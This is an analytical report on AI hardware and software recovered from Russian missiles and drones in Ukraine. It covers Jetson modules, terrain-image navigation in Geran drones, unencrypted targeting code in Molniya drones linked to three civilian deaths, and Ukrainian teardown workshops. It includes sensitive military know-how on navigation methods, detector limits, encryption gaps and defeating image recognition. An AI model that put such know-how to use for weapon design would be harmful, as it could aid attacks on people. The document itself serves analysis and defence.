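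### The S-71M missile

On 12 August 2026, DIU reported a Jetson Orin in the S-71M Monochrome, a new Russian air-launched cruise missile. Levytska, in *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile*, quotes DIU's conclusion that the component "may indicate" the use of AI. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile*, the marking on the chip, TE980M-A1, is that of a 16-gigabyte Jetson Orin NX, which can perform up to 157 trillion operations a second. This module is considerably more powerful than the developer kit in the Shahed.

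The date of manufacture is less certain. The Insider reported that the markings indicate March 2025, while HotHardware says the processor was packaged in October 2025. These might be two stages of production, or one outlet may have misread the code. Either date is long after the Western restrictions of 2022. OODA Loop points out that the Orin NX came out a year after Nvidia closed its Russian offices, so the module can't be left over from pre-war stock even if both dates are wrong.

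Nobody has publicly established what the module did. HotHardware cites unnamed analysts who think it "likely" ran automatic target detection and terminal guidance using a Chinese camera, the Honpho TS130C-01. But ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia's New Monokhrom Missile* (2026), which relays DIU's statement, places that camera in the jet-powered Geran-4 drone.

Some reports mistakenly place the Geran-4's camera in the S-71M because DIU published 35 components from several weapons at once. These included a radar seeker that Russia fits to Geran-2 drones and parts from the Kinzhal ballistic missile. ArmyInform introduces the components as parts of the S-71M before naming the other weapons, and OODA Loop places all 35 in the missile. With the camera correctly attributed to the Geran-4, the public record contains a Jetson in the S-71M but no camera for it to work with.

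Janes reported, citing DIU, that the related S-71K missile has a basic inertial navigation system and no seeker for the final approach, so it can only fly to a programmed point. Adding a Jetson to such a design would make equal sense whether the builders wanted the missile to recognise its target or to navigate by terrain images, as Russian drones began to do in numbers soon afterwards.

### Image-based navigation in the Geran drones

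On 5 October 2026, an entry for the "Susanin", a cylindrical navigation device with a lens, appeared on the portal. According to Centrum.cz's *Kyjev shání výrobce ruského modulu Susanin*, DIU asked the public for its maker, country of origin, date of manufacture and specifications. The name probably refers to a Russian folk hero who led Polish soldiers into a swamp.

Interfax-Ukraine's *GUR publishes data on new modification of Russian Geran-4 UAVs* reported that DIU had found the device in the latest version of the Geran-4 and a similar one in the K5 version of the Geran-5, a larger jet-powered type. Beskrestnov drew public attention to the device in the same month. He said that even ordinary Google satellite pictures were good enough for basic navigation. Murdoch (2026) also highlighted this point in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*.

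*Geran-5 K5-K and Russia's Bet on Susanin Jamming-Resistant Navigation* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) explains how the system works, drawing partly on Russian Telegram channels. Before launch, the crew loads pictures of selected areas along the route. In flight, an inertial system estimates the drone's position, but the estimate becomes less accurate with distance. When the drone reaches one of the selected areas, a downward-facing camera photographs the ground, and the computer looks for the best match among the stored pictures. The drone then uses the position from the match to correct its course. Satellite navigation, if available, narrows the area the computer must search. If there is no reliable match, the drone flies on by inertial navigation to the next area.

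This works best over cities, where there are many straight lines and sharp contrasts, and over plains with roads, power lines and rivers. It works badly or not at all over water, snow and steppe, and in fog. New buildings or floods can make the stored pictures out of date. Russian sources claim accuracy within a few metres near the target, but UNN's *How the Russians made their "Gerans" even more dangerous*, citing the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, calls it a backup that is less accurate than satellite navigation and noticeably worse at night. The American Tomahawk missile used the same idea long ago, but its use in a drone that Russia builds in large numbers is new.

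A Geran-5 K5-K then came down almost intact in a Ukrainian field, which gave DIU an unusually good specimen. LB.ua's *У ГУР розповіли про нову модифікацію Герані* (2026) reported in November that the computer inside the Susanin unit was a Coke Pi, a Chinese counterpart of the Raspberry Pi, in a marked plastic case, and that a dual-band camera supplied the images. DIU had already found a similar unit, called "Sosiska" (sausage), in another drone, the Gerbera-2, where it was used instead to spot and track interceptors.

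This is the clearest public example of why a part doesn't establish a capability, since practically the same small computer was used for navigation in one drone and to watch for pursuers in another. The Geran-4 is a second example. DIU found an American magnetometer in it, a sensor that measures magnetic fields, and explained that it reduces the drift of the gyroscopes in the inertial system. The part therefore doesn't establish that the drone navigates by the Earth's magnetic field, although *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground* (Stanovych, 2026) reported in December 2026 that, according to a Ukrainian presidential adviser, Russia was studying that method.

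Matching a picture to a stored reference does not require a neural network, so a Susanin unit may contain no weights. Its stored pictures may be more useful to the defender than a detector would be, because they cover the route from the launch point to the target, and sets from several drones might reveal preferred routes. DIU's published findings on the K5-K describe what the stored pictures are for but don't include any of them.

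### What a parts list gives an opponent

The parts limit what software the weapon can run, but the S-71M's memory excludes almost no detectors. Its module has 16 gigabytes, enough to hold about 70 copies of the largest YOLO26 detector at four bytes per weight, though the operating system and video also need some of that space.

Processing speed is the tighter limit because the weapon is moving. The table shows how far three of the weapons fly between pictures if the computer processes six a second, a rate the smallest detectors exceeded on a Raspberry Pi 5 in the fish-farming benchmark. It also shows how long each takes to fly one kilometre, which CSIS gives as the average range of target recognition in combat.

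| Weapon | Speed | Time to cover 1 km | Distance flown between pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2U | 60 km/h (cruising) | 60 seconds | 2.8 m |
| Lancet-3 | 110 km/h (advertised maximum) | 33 seconds | 5.1 m |
| Geran-5 K5-K | 450 km/h (cruising) | 8 seconds | 21 m |

Six frames a second would be enough for a V2U, and its Jetson is probably faster than that. At 450 km/h, a drone that relied on a small Raspberry Pi-type board to detect a vehicle would have about 48 frames to find it, confirm it and steer. Checking the course against the ground a few times during a long flight is far easier, which fits DIU's description of the unit. The calculation doesn't rule out a detector in the K5-K, but it makes a large one unlikely on that board. The drone also carries a separate tracker, about which DIU has published little.

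The camera's waveband is more directly useful to the defender. The V2U's Sony sensor detects visible light, while the Shahed MS has an infrared camera. Thermal infrared cameras detect heat, so they may not pick up a painted pattern that confuses a visible-light detector, but they will pick up a warm engine. An army that knows the waveband can therefore choose between paint, covers and false heat sources before it knows anything about the AI model.

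The dual-band camera in the K5-K complicates the choice. Stanovych reports the adviser's warning that Ukraine may have to "revisit the question of light masking", above all on roads and highways, if camera-guided drones attack at night in large numbers. Darkening the roads would hide landmarks from a visible-light camera but would do much less against a thermal camera, which can see roads and rivers by their temperature. LB.ua's report of DIU's account doesn't say which two bands the K5-K uses. Identifying a part could thus lead to a countermeasure, the fourth level of recovery, but as of December 2026 light masking was only a suggestion.

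Once examiners identify the computer, they also know which software to expect. Nvidia supplies tools for preparing and running neural networks on Jetson modules, and builders who buy the modules will generally use them. Examiners can then learn in advance which file formats to look for and which protections the builder could have switched on. They can also consult public research on weaknesses in the TX2 and Zynq chips.

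Finally, engineers can buy the same module. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* gives the price of the one in the V2U as $249. With a bought module, they can measure how fast different detectors run, train a surrogate model of a realistic size, and practise reading the storage without risking the only surviving wreck. But the bought module lacks the enemy's weights and any keys or settings that the builder added, so a method that works on it may fail on the captured one.

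Builders can make this work harder by hiding what the parts are. UA.News' *Most of the foreign components of the new Russian Gerani-5* reported that Russia continued to obscure the markings on Texas Instruments signal processors and Murata motion sensors. DIU takes this as a sign that sanctions hurt, which may be true, but the obscured markings also slow down anyone who wants to buy the same part for tests.

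### Nvidia's reply on resale

Nvidia has not disputed that its modules turn up in Russian weapons, but it denies selling them in Russia. According to The Insider, The New York Times showed Nvidia photographs of recovered hardware, and the company confirmed that the device pictured was a Jetson Orin. In a 2025 statement to Tom's Hardware, after the Shahed teardown, Nvidia called the modules "consumer-grade products" that were "not designed for military purposes" and said it would cut off any distributor that violated American export controls.

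In a more modest statement about the S-71M in August 2026, Nvidia repeated its description of the product but added that used Jetsons were available through many resellers and that it "cannot track products after they are sold". It promised "appropriate action" against any customer found to be violating the controls, instead of promising to cut off distributors. The change makes sense if many of the modules are second-hand, though Nvidia gave no figures. The S-71M's module was recent, so if it was second-hand, its first owner can't have kept it for long.

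UNN, in a report on Ukrainian sanctions, cited media accounts that the Russian company IDS had bought Nvidia products through an intermediary in Uzbekistan. The Insider reported that Ukrainian authorities estimate about 60 per cent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive via China. Neither report shows how any particular recovered module reached Russia.

The proposed remedies mostly concern the first sale. IISS's *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (2025) recommends stronger controls on end use and more accountability for distributors. The Institute for Science and International Security recommends that manufacturers sell critical parts directly and keep some of them out of China. These measures could make large, repeated purchases harder to hide, but they would do little to stop students or small firms from reselling individual $249 boards.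 A factory that builds thousands of drones can probably get its computers this way for a while, at a higher price.

The other difficulty is that Russia can replace American parts with Chinese ones. Shumlianskyi, in *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology*, reports that Chinese components made up 65 per cent of the foreign electronics identified in Geran-2 drones by May 2026. American parts still made up more than 70 per cent of the foreign components in the two newer jet-powered drones examined, and some were made as recently as early 2026. But the K5-K matches terrain images on a Chinese computer board, and tighter control of Jetsons would not have stopped Russia from fitting it.

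## The Molniya drones of 2026 and their unencrypted targeting software

In the summer of 2026, Ukrainian investigators said they had recovered Russian Molniya drones with a Jetson Orin on board, found that the module was not encrypted and opened its files. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reported their account in The New York Times on 24 August.

### An attack drone without an antenna

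The Molniya is a small, cheap fixed-wing attack drone that Russia builds from plywood, aluminium tubes and foam. It carries up to 5 kg of explosives for 30 to 60 km, depending on the version, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal. The city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 km from the front line, is well within range of every version.

An operator usually flies the Molniya by radio, so the defenders can jam it. By April 2026, shortly before the AI tests began, Ukrinform's *Fedorov rules out mass installation of anti-drone nets in Zaporizhzhia* had reported on a briefing by Ivan Fedorov, who heads the regional administration. He said his forces could shoot down dozens of Molniyas in a day, sometimes close to a hundred, and jammed many others.

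On 1 July, Serhii Beskrestnov, then an adviser to the defence minister, reported that a Molniya without a control antenna had attacked a Ukrainian facility. It carried only a camera and a computer, a setup he had previously seen only on the V2U. He concluded that Russia was using the V2U to train its neural network. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* noted that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed which chip was inside. At this stage the public evidence barely reached the first level of recovery.

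Two days later Beskrestnov wrote that Russia had begun using the new version "en masse" in Zaporizhzhia (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*). He warned that drone detectors, which listen for radio signals, no longer gave protection. According to 24 Kanal, he also said that the military would work out its response without publicity. This is a reason not to infer much from what Ukraine hasn't said about these drones since.

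Ukrainian air-defence specialists date the first AI-guided Molniya flights to May. Russia had begun testing self-targeting on the V2U some months earlier, though in some of those trials the AI steered only the last stretch. These details come from *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, Antena 3's Romanian version of the Times report. According to the same article, Russia could follow tests of a drone that sends nothing back because Russian reconnaissance drones often film the strikes and Russia probably has informants in the city who report the damage.

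This is a crude way to test a detector, because film from another aircraft shows where the drone hit but not which objects the detector found on the way or how high it scored them. Ukrainian engineers who recover a drone in working order may therefore learn more from a flight than the Russian developers do.

### The attack on the petrol station

On 6 July a group of about half a dozen drones flew towards Zaporizhzhia. None of them transmitted radio signals, according to Fedorov, the city's air-defence commander and a crew on duty that day. One was heading for a petrol station. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* says it failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS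 called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

According to the officials and experts Kramer interviewed, people had programmed the drone to fly to that particular station and, once it was close, to choose the exact object itself, "most likely propane tanks". Its target is uncertain because it hit the wall before reaching any tanks. It may still have been navigating when it crashed, or it may have recognised a tank and steered straight at it with the building in between.

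Local officials said that the other targets of these tests included petrol pumps and military recruitment centres, and that they didn't know why Russia had chosen them. A propane tank looks much the same at every station, so it is a good object for a detector to learn. A recruitment centre is an ordinary building, so a drone would presumably have to find it by position. The testers may also have chosen tanks because a burning petrol station is easy to see from a reconnaissance drone, but this is a guess.

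### What the investigators reportedly read

Officials described two kinds of material. The first was a set of terrain images loaded onto the module so that the drone could stay on course by following landmarks. The Geran drones use stored images in a similar way. Images from a Molniya would show the approach to one target in one city, so the purpose of the tests would be fairly clear even without any code.

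The second was program code that showed which types of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. Kramer gives propane tanks as the example. Spider's Web's *Maszyna sama wybrała cel i zabiła. Ten dzień zapisze się w historii* (2026), a Polish retelling, names petrol stations as well as propane tanks, and adds that the investigators could read the navigation algorithms and that the drone decided according to preloaded priorities. These additions may be loose paraphrase, since the article relies on the Times for the facts.

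A list of priorities, if there was one, would be more useful than the class list, because the labels alone don't show which objects are targets. A detector can also label things that the drone has no instruction to hit, such as rivers or roads that help it navigate. The officials spoke of objects to "recognize and attack", which suggests that they had also read the part of the program that acts on the detector's output.

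The published accounts leave out the number of categories, the confidence threshold, and what the drone is instructed to do if it arrives and recognises nothing. It might circle and search, dive at the programmed point, or fly on until its battery is empty. For people protecting a petrol station, those instructions would be among the most useful lines in the program, and reading them requires no knowledge of the neural network.

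The claim reaches the second level of the four-level scale because the examiners read software and stored data. The third level requires a copy of the weights. If the module ran a detector and nothing on it was encrypted, anyone who copied its whole storage also copied the weights. The examiners may even have opened the model file, because developers often save the category names in it. So it seems likely that a Ukrainian laboratory has the file.

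But no public report seems to describe anyone copying the weights, running the detector on other pictures or looking for its errors. Deschide.MD's *Cipuri americane NVIDIA, descoperite în rachetele și dronele rusești*, a Moldovan article from some months after the attack, still mentions only software, images and target categories. The lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has done these things, so the third level remains plausible here, though unproven.

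### How much outsiders could check

The findings all come from Ukrainian officials, soldiers and experts. The table separates the findings that other people could confirm from those they had to take on trust.

| Finding | Who reported it | Public confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| The drones carried a Jetson Orin | Ukrainian investigators | Reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and Nvidia recognised the product |
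| The drones had no antenna | Ukrainian officials, and Beskrestnov before the attack | Beskrestnov's photograph of another drone |
| The group sent no radio signals on 6 July | Fedorov, the air-defence commander and a duty crew | None |
| The module held terrain images | Ukrainian officials | None |
| The code named target categories | Ukrainian officials | None |
| The fatal drone chose its own target | Officials and experts, by inference | None |

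Nvidia's confirmation is solid because the company had no interest in giving it, but it covers only the hardware.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the Times article, so it is unclear which drone the files came from. Meduza understood the officials to mean the module in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, while Tom's Hardware writes that the modules from this attack and from intact test drones all lacked encryption. The files could have come from the fatal drone only if its storage survived the explosion. If the investigators read the target categories only in the intact drones, the link to the deaths depends on the similarity between the drones. That inference would be reasonable, since the drones flew over the same city in the same weeks, but it would be weaker evidence than files from the wreck.

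The argument for autonomy also depends more on the files than the press coverage suggests. Antena 3 acknowledges that a missing antenna proves little, because a drone can follow a programmed route with the kind of autopilot that aircraft have had for decades, but argues that such a drone wouldn't need an Nvidia chip. However, these drones also held terrain pictures, and matching those to the camera's view takes a computer too. A Molniya with a camera, an Nvidia Jetson and no antenna could therefore fly to a fixed point without recognising anything there.

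Bondar called the module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. If the officials described the target categories correctly, they are better proof than the module itself, because navigation doesn't require a list of things to attack. The categories are also harder for outsiders to check, though publishing part of the code or having a foreign laboratory examine one module would settle much of this.

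There are still reasons to believe the officials. Beskrestnov described a Molniya with the same equipment five days before the deaths, so nobody invented the pattern afterwards to explain them. The builder has to switch on encryption on a Jetson, so its absence is unsurprising. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister (not the regional head), told the Times that Ukraine has tested its own self-targeting system against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea, so Ukrainian engineers would also know what to look for.

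However, Ukraine benefits from the story, which puts pressure on the companies and countries through which Western chips reach Russia. It is also a little odd that officials revealed the missing encryption, since an intelligence service that can read an enemy's software usually wants it to stay unencrypted. They may already have copied what they needed, or they may have expected Russia to encrypt the software soon anyway. The local commanders who spoke to reporters may also have cared more about warning the public than about protecting a source of intelligence. The account is probably right in its main points, but the exact contents of the code remain uncertain.

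### Intact drones and the missing encryption

Some of the AI-guided drones exploded on impact and others failed to detonate. Ukrainian officials showed reporters debris from two that had stayed largely intact. Such duds are valuable because the warhead sits close to the computer, so an explosion can destroy the storage. If the module still starts, examiners also have black-box access to the model.

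Examiners can also compare files from several duds. Files that differ between two drones are probably specific to the mission, such as terrain images and the programmed destination, while identical files probably belong to the common software, including the detector. If the detector changes between a drone from May and one from July, the comparison indicates how often Russia retrains it, and so how long a countermeasure based on it is likely to last. Nobody has said publicly that Ukrainian examiners did this, but it requires only two readable drives.

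A drone without a radio also can't receive an order to erase itself. It would have to detect that it had crashed or lost its way, and the loss of the RQ-170 suggested that such a trigger can easily fail. Russia could have fitted a simple trigger, such as a timer that wipes the drive some minutes after launch. The intact modules were readable, so these drones either had no trigger or had one that didn't work.

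Anti-drone nets may also provide specimens. Ukrinform's *In Zaporizhzhia, Russian Molniya caught in anti-drone net* reported that a Molniya had become stuck in the netting over a road in the region. This happened before the AI tests, so the drone was presumably an ordinary radio-controlled one, but a net would stop an AI-guided Molniya in the same way, sometimes without setting off the warhead. On 1 July, Beskrestnov also sought specimens by asking people to tell him or their commanders about any Russian drones or components they found.

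The reason Russia sent the drones without encryption is unknown. The simplest guess is that the developers first wanted to find out whether the drone could recognise a tank at all and left security for later. Secure boot keys are permanent, so it makes sense to wait until the design has settled before setting them.

Encryption would also have made the drones more work to prepare. Each Jetson Orin derives its own passphrase, so a drive encrypted for one module won't open in another. Without encryption, a workshop can prepare one drive and copy it for every drone. This would be convenient for a test that used cheap drones in waves.

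The developers may also have thought there was little to protect. Their terrain images could have come from public satellite maps, and anyone who saw the strikes could work out that petrol stations were among the targets. The developers would probably replace the detector after the tests. They may have relied on the warhead to destroy the computer, or known that encryption gives limited protection when a module still starts.

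Each of these reasons would be weaker for a drone in regular production. Since 24 August Russia has known that its opponents can read the modules, and Nvidia supplies the encryption with the product, so later Molniyas may well be harder to read. Public reports don't seem to settle whether they are. The case is evidence that Russia protected a test series carelessly, but it doesn't establish that Russian weapons in general are readable.

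### Nets and plastic sheets

The new Molniyas evaded both jamming and radio-signal detectors, leaving mostly physical defences. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reported on 9 July that Ukraine had shot down an AI-equipped Molniya, which it called the first confirmed interception of this version. Ukrainian crews also use interceptor drones, which still have human pilots.

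The region also protects its roads with more than 385 km of netting, according to Spider's Web. The nets predate the AI tests. Ukrinform's *Over 200 km roads with anti‑drone protection planned in Zaporizhzhia* reported that Ivan Fedorov's administration had covered 6.5 km of the Orikhiv highway and planned to cover more than 200 km of road. Nets stop drones regardless of their software, so this programme did not depend on the recovered code.

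Fedorov had said there were no plans for large-scale netting in Zaporizhzhia because shooting down and jamming Molniyas worked better. The argument about jamming doesn't apply to a drone without a radio link.

Tom's Hardware describes plastic sheeting propped at odd angles around propane tanks at petrol stations to confuse image recognition. 24ur's *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, a Slovenian report, says that residents put up the sheets so that the algorithm won't recognise the shape of its target. The idea is sound in principle. If the training pictures showed bare cylinders, a tank behind slanted surfaces will differ from them in outline and shading. It is unclear how reliably this works, as no one appears to have published a comparison of attacks on covered and uncovered tanks.

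No source connects the sheets with the discovery of propane tanks in the code. If they were connected, this would be a case of the fourth level, knowledge used against the weapon. But people in Zaporizhzhia could see that the drones were targeting petrol stations, and they didn't need software analysis to decide to hide the most flammable part of a station. The sheets could have been a response to the code, the pattern of attacks or both. Russian crews had tried a similar idea by June 2026, when RFE/RL reported on military vehicles painted with "dazzle" patterns.

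The sheets may also only shift the danger to another part of the station. The drone would still fly to the station it was programmed to attack, and if it couldn't find the tank, it might pick a pump instead or dive at the programmed point. A plastic sheet gives no protection against a blast a few metres away.

Engineers can't tell from the class list which angle, colour or size of sheet would make the detector miss a tank. With the model file, they could photograph a tank under different sheets, run the detector on the pictures and choose the arrangement that gave the lowest scores. If Ukraine has the weights from the Molniya modules, it could run this test without waiting for another drone to arrive.

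## Ukrainian workshops that read the software of downed drones

Ukrainian specialists routinely open downed drones. Radio Svoboda's *Що бачить російський дрон* (2026), published in June by RFE/RL's Ukrainian service, describes a hidden workshop of the 310th electronic warfare regiment, which belongs to Ukraine's 30th Marine Corps. Its staff read the code of Shahed and Molniya attack drones and of Orlan, Zala and Supercam drones, which Russia uses mainly for reconnaissance. The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (2026), published in October, describes an institution under the Defence Ministry that takes apart missiles as well as drones. The institution let reporters in on condition that they not name it or the people inside.

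An electronic warfare regiment jams and deceives enemy drones, so its workshop mostly looks for things that crews can use soon. The institution also looks for weaknesses and tries to anticipate what Russian engineers will do next.

### What arrives from the field

Most wrecks are in poor condition for study. In a cornfield north of Kyiv, reporters for The Kyiv Independent's *With Kyiv's air defense crews as they race to keep up* (2026) saw only scattered pieces of blackened metal left from a Geran that fighter jets had shot down. Such a piece may still carry a legible chip marking, but the 310th regiment's workshop works on intact modules.

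Some drones come down whole because they run out of fuel. Others land because Ukrainian electronic warfare has deceived them, as Trench Art's *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones* (2025) reported. In The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (2026), an officer with the call sign "Secret", who runs electronic warfare for a territorial defence brigade, described a third way. Some drones turn back when they lose their signal, so his unit switches its jammer on and off to keep them circling until they run out of fuel. He didn't say what happens to these drones afterwards, but a drone with an empty tank is less likely to burn when it comes down.

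Army sappers remove the warhead before the workshop's technicians start work. A Geran-5's warhead weighs roughly 90 kg, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia builds 3,000 jet drones monthly to counter Ukrainian interceptors, HUR says* (2026).

Some parts probably never reach a laboratory because people trade them as military trophies. Analysts studied pictures of Geran electronics on a Ukrainian website for such trades for The Insider's *New anti-jamming antenna on Russian Geran-4 drone*.

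### Frequencies before code

The regiment's workshop first establishes the radio frequencies. Adevărul's *Războiul nevăzut. Cum blochează ucrainenii dronele rusești, undă cu undă*, a Romanian account of an interview with the commander of another electronic warfare company, explains why. A radio-controlled drone uses one frequency for commands and another for video, and a jammer can break either link. When a drone appears, an operator reports its position and type within 20 to 30 seconds. The jamming crews then work much faster if they already know which frequencies that type uses.

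The commander said that many drones now have two or three control channels and four video channels and switch between them constantly. A captured radio is therefore more useful than a recording of its signals, because the recording contains only the channels the drone used at the time, while the radio's settings may show all the channels it can use.

Haladei reported in *Russian Shahed and Gerbera drones form radio network for real-time control* (November 2025) that Serhii Beskrestnov had published pictures of modems from several downed Shaheds. Beskrestnov had previously known of one Chinese-made type, which worked between 1300 and 1500 MHz. The new modems used other bands, so jammers built for that range have no effect on them.

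Knowledge of the radio link can also be used to deceive a drone. For a time, Secret's unit exploited a command that told a drone to reconnect to its operator. The drone dropped its connection, failed to make a new one and fell to the ground. If the unit got the command from a captured drone, this is an example of the fourth level of recovery, knowledge used against the weapon. But his soldiers may have worked it out from intercepted signals.

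None of this works on drones without a radio, such as the AI-guided Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia, so the files on their computers matter much more.

### Boards, code and passwords

After the frequencies, the workshop examines the boards and the code. Radio Svoboda reports that the mass-produced Molniya takes little time and the Orlan takes the longest. That makes sense, since a workshop that receives many nearly identical Molniyas only has to find out once where the builders store the settings. The Orlan is a reconnaissance drone that is supposed to return, so its makers have more reason to invest in protecting it. These Molniyas were presumably ordinary radio-controlled ones, because Russia had only started flying the AI-guided version in May.

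If the data is encrypted, the technicians have to work on the board itself and sometimes need a password. That takes longer and can damage the only specimen. Mass production may help the examiner again here, because if a factory sets the same password on a whole batch, discovering it once exposes every drone in the batch.

Reading code in this way is the second level of recovery. If the storage also held a detector, the technicians would learn little from opening its weights file, which is a long list of numbers. They would have to run the model on pictures and measure its errors, which requires different skills from a radio technician's.

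A summary of an article in *The Economist* (Bereziuk) describes a laboratory in Kyiv whose engineers found a written note inside a drone, probably from a Russian engineer. According to the note, Telegram bots now controlled the drones and sent flight data and live video to human operators. The note could have been false, so the engineers would have had to check it against the drone's software or its traffic on the mobile network.

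### Missing markings and closed documentation

Researchers at the Defence Ministry institution first document a drone's basic features. They then dismantle it, map its internal systems, trace the components to their makers and work out what each part does. The last step goes beyond the parts lists on the War&Sanctions portal.

That portal, which gives an idea of the volume of work, listed 5,816 foreign components from 202 weapons in August 2026, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Geran-4* (2026). DIU had added 282 components and 12 weapons since March.

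Russian builders have made tracing harder. The researchers showed The Kyiv Independent antenna chips with the identifying markings scratched off. One of them said that this "does not make identification impossible", but it now takes special equipment and time, and the institution is short of both. Examiners can learn a lot from a chip they can identify. For example, Militarnyi's *Defence Intelligence of Ukraine Finds Extensive Western Components in Russian Geran-4 Drone* gives the model, Chinese maker and month of manufacture of the drone's satellite receiver.

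Reconstructing a Russian technology can take months or even years, the researchers said. Ukraine lacks the equipment, money and specialists for it. Foreign partners help, but the researchers didn't name their countries or describe the help. The US military has the ability, since it copied a captured Shahed to make the LUCAS drone, but it did so to build a weapon for its own use.

Even with this help, some components are nearly impossible to understand without the manufacturer's confidential documents, which manufacturers are often unwilling to share. They may fear that the documents will leak to competitors, or see no benefit in admitting how well they know a part found in a Russian drone.

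An AI module is probably easier to analyse than many other parts, because Nvidia documents the Jetson publicly, while a specialised chip in an anti-jamming antenna may have no public documentation. An institution could therefore need a year to analyse an antenna but only an afternoon for an unprotected detector file, even if the detector is the more advanced technology.

### How findings reach the units

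Some findings are public. Beskrestnov posts pictures of captured parts on Telegram, where any unit can see them. DIU's portal has interactive 3D models, and Army Recognition reported that the Geran-3 reconstruction gives engineers and air defenders a precise model to train on. Secret said that he expects his soldiers to identify unfamiliar signals, test countermeasures on their own and share what works with other units. Much of the exchange thus seems to happen between units, without a central laboratory.

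Publication can help Russia, which reads the same channels. Russian engineers learn little from a picture of a captured modem, as they must assume that some of their modems survive. Beskrestnov is much stricter about strike footage. In mid-October 2026 he asked people not to post it because it helps Russia check whether the Gerans' optical target recognition works, according to Adevărul's *Fără GPS, dar tot ajung la țintă*.

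Findings, however quick, are also of limited use to a unit that can't get the equipment to exploit them. Russian pilots have moved some of their video links to frequencies that Secret's equipment can neither detect nor jam. He once waited ten or eleven months for twelve devices that depended on American chips, when he needed around 150.

### Four to six months against two or three

The institution's researchers estimate that an effective countermeasure usually takes four to six months, while Russia can introduce its next changes after two or three. At those rates, Russia makes one to three further changes before Ukraine has answered the first. They called the interval a "window of opportunity" in which Russia can build and use an improvement in quantity.

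These estimates come from people who do the work, and they may vary a great deal from case to case. The researchers also didn't say how the time divides between understanding the drone and building and distributing a countermeasure. Understanding a frequency change may take a day, but when the change is a faster airframe, building and distributing the countermeasure must take most of the time.

The comparison also makes Ukraine's position look worse than it is in one way, because a new modification doesn't always make the work on the previous one obsolete. When DIU described the updated Geran-4 in October 2026, it listed a new warhead, a Russian-made engine and new navigation aids, but said that the other electronics were the same as in earlier models (Interfax-Ukraine). What Ukraine had learned about those electronics still applied. But a software change can take effect at once. Secret said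 that his unit sometimes loses the ability to bring down a type of drone overnight, and a new detector would also need no new parts.

A larger institution could work on several modifications at once and finish an answer every two or three months. Each answer would still be late, but there would be fewer gaps between them. The researchers' own explanation is also mostly about scale. They believe Russia has similar institutions that are several times larger.

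### The intact Geran-3

A complete Geran-3, a jet-powered version of the Shahed, hangs in the institution's stairwell. It ran out of fuel in 2025 and landed in sand without exploding. Someone had written "greetings to Serhii from the engineers" on its body, which the researchers took for a message to Beskrestnov. If they were right, the builders expect Ukrainian researchers to open their drones, which gives them a reason to protect the files.

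The drone had a jet engine, a camera and a mesh modem, which passes video and commands from one drone to the next. An operator can therefore control a drone far beyond the range of his own transmitter, change its target in flight and chase a moving train. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine recovers Russia's undamaged Geran-3 jet kamikaze drone* describes an undamaged Geran-3 whose camera and modem still worked. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Captures Intact Russian Shahed-3 Drone, Uncovering Advanced Systems and Foreign Components* dates the first report of the find to 26 November. That Geran-3 may or may not be the aircraft in the stairwell.

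In 2025 Ukrainian examiners knew what the Geran-3 could do, but not whether Russia would build it in large numbers. One clue was the serial number U-36 on a Geran-3 that came down in late June. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's interceptor drone downs Russia's jet-propelled Shahed UAV in historic first* took it as a sign of limited production. If the factory numbered the drones from 1 and each was equally likely to be found, the usual estimate from a single serial number is twice the number minus one, which gives 71 drones. This estimate is very uncertain, because even with 720 drones there would have been a 5 per cent chance of finding a number no higher than 36. An estimate of past production is also weak evidence of the next year's.

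Russia did begin mass production, but of other models. DIU said in September 2026 that Russia had stopped producing the Geran-3 and was making about 3,000 newer Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones a month. Russia had finished preparing the Geran-4 for mass production by January and used it in combat from May, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Ukraine's defence intelligence details Russia's new Geran-4 jet-powered strike drone* (2026). Ukrainian military data in Reuters' *Ukraine races to counter Russia's jet-powered drone attacks* show about 450 launches of drones in the jet-powered speed range in June and about 2,850 in August.

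By the researchers' estimate, there was enough time to prepare. *Ukraine identifies 45 foreign components in Russia's Geran-3 drones* (Shevko, 2025) reported that DIU published its teardown of the Geran-3 on 16 September 2025, and six months later would have been March 2026. But when Ukraine's military tested new interceptor drones in early July, many were hard to control at speeds that sometimes exceeded 400 km/h, and some crashed. By late September, Ukraine was shooting down only 57 per cent of the jet-powered drones, President Zelensky said. The economy minister, Oleksandr Kravchenko, admitted in The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's interceptor tech outpaced by Russia's jet-powered Geran-5 drones* (2026) that "we had not fully anticipated" how quickly Russia would develop them.

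In autumn 2025, Ukraine faced far more propeller-driven Shaheds than jets, and buying fast interceptors would have meant taking money from something else. A single drone wasn't enough evidence to decide whether to do that, so this wasn't simply a failure to act on intelligence.

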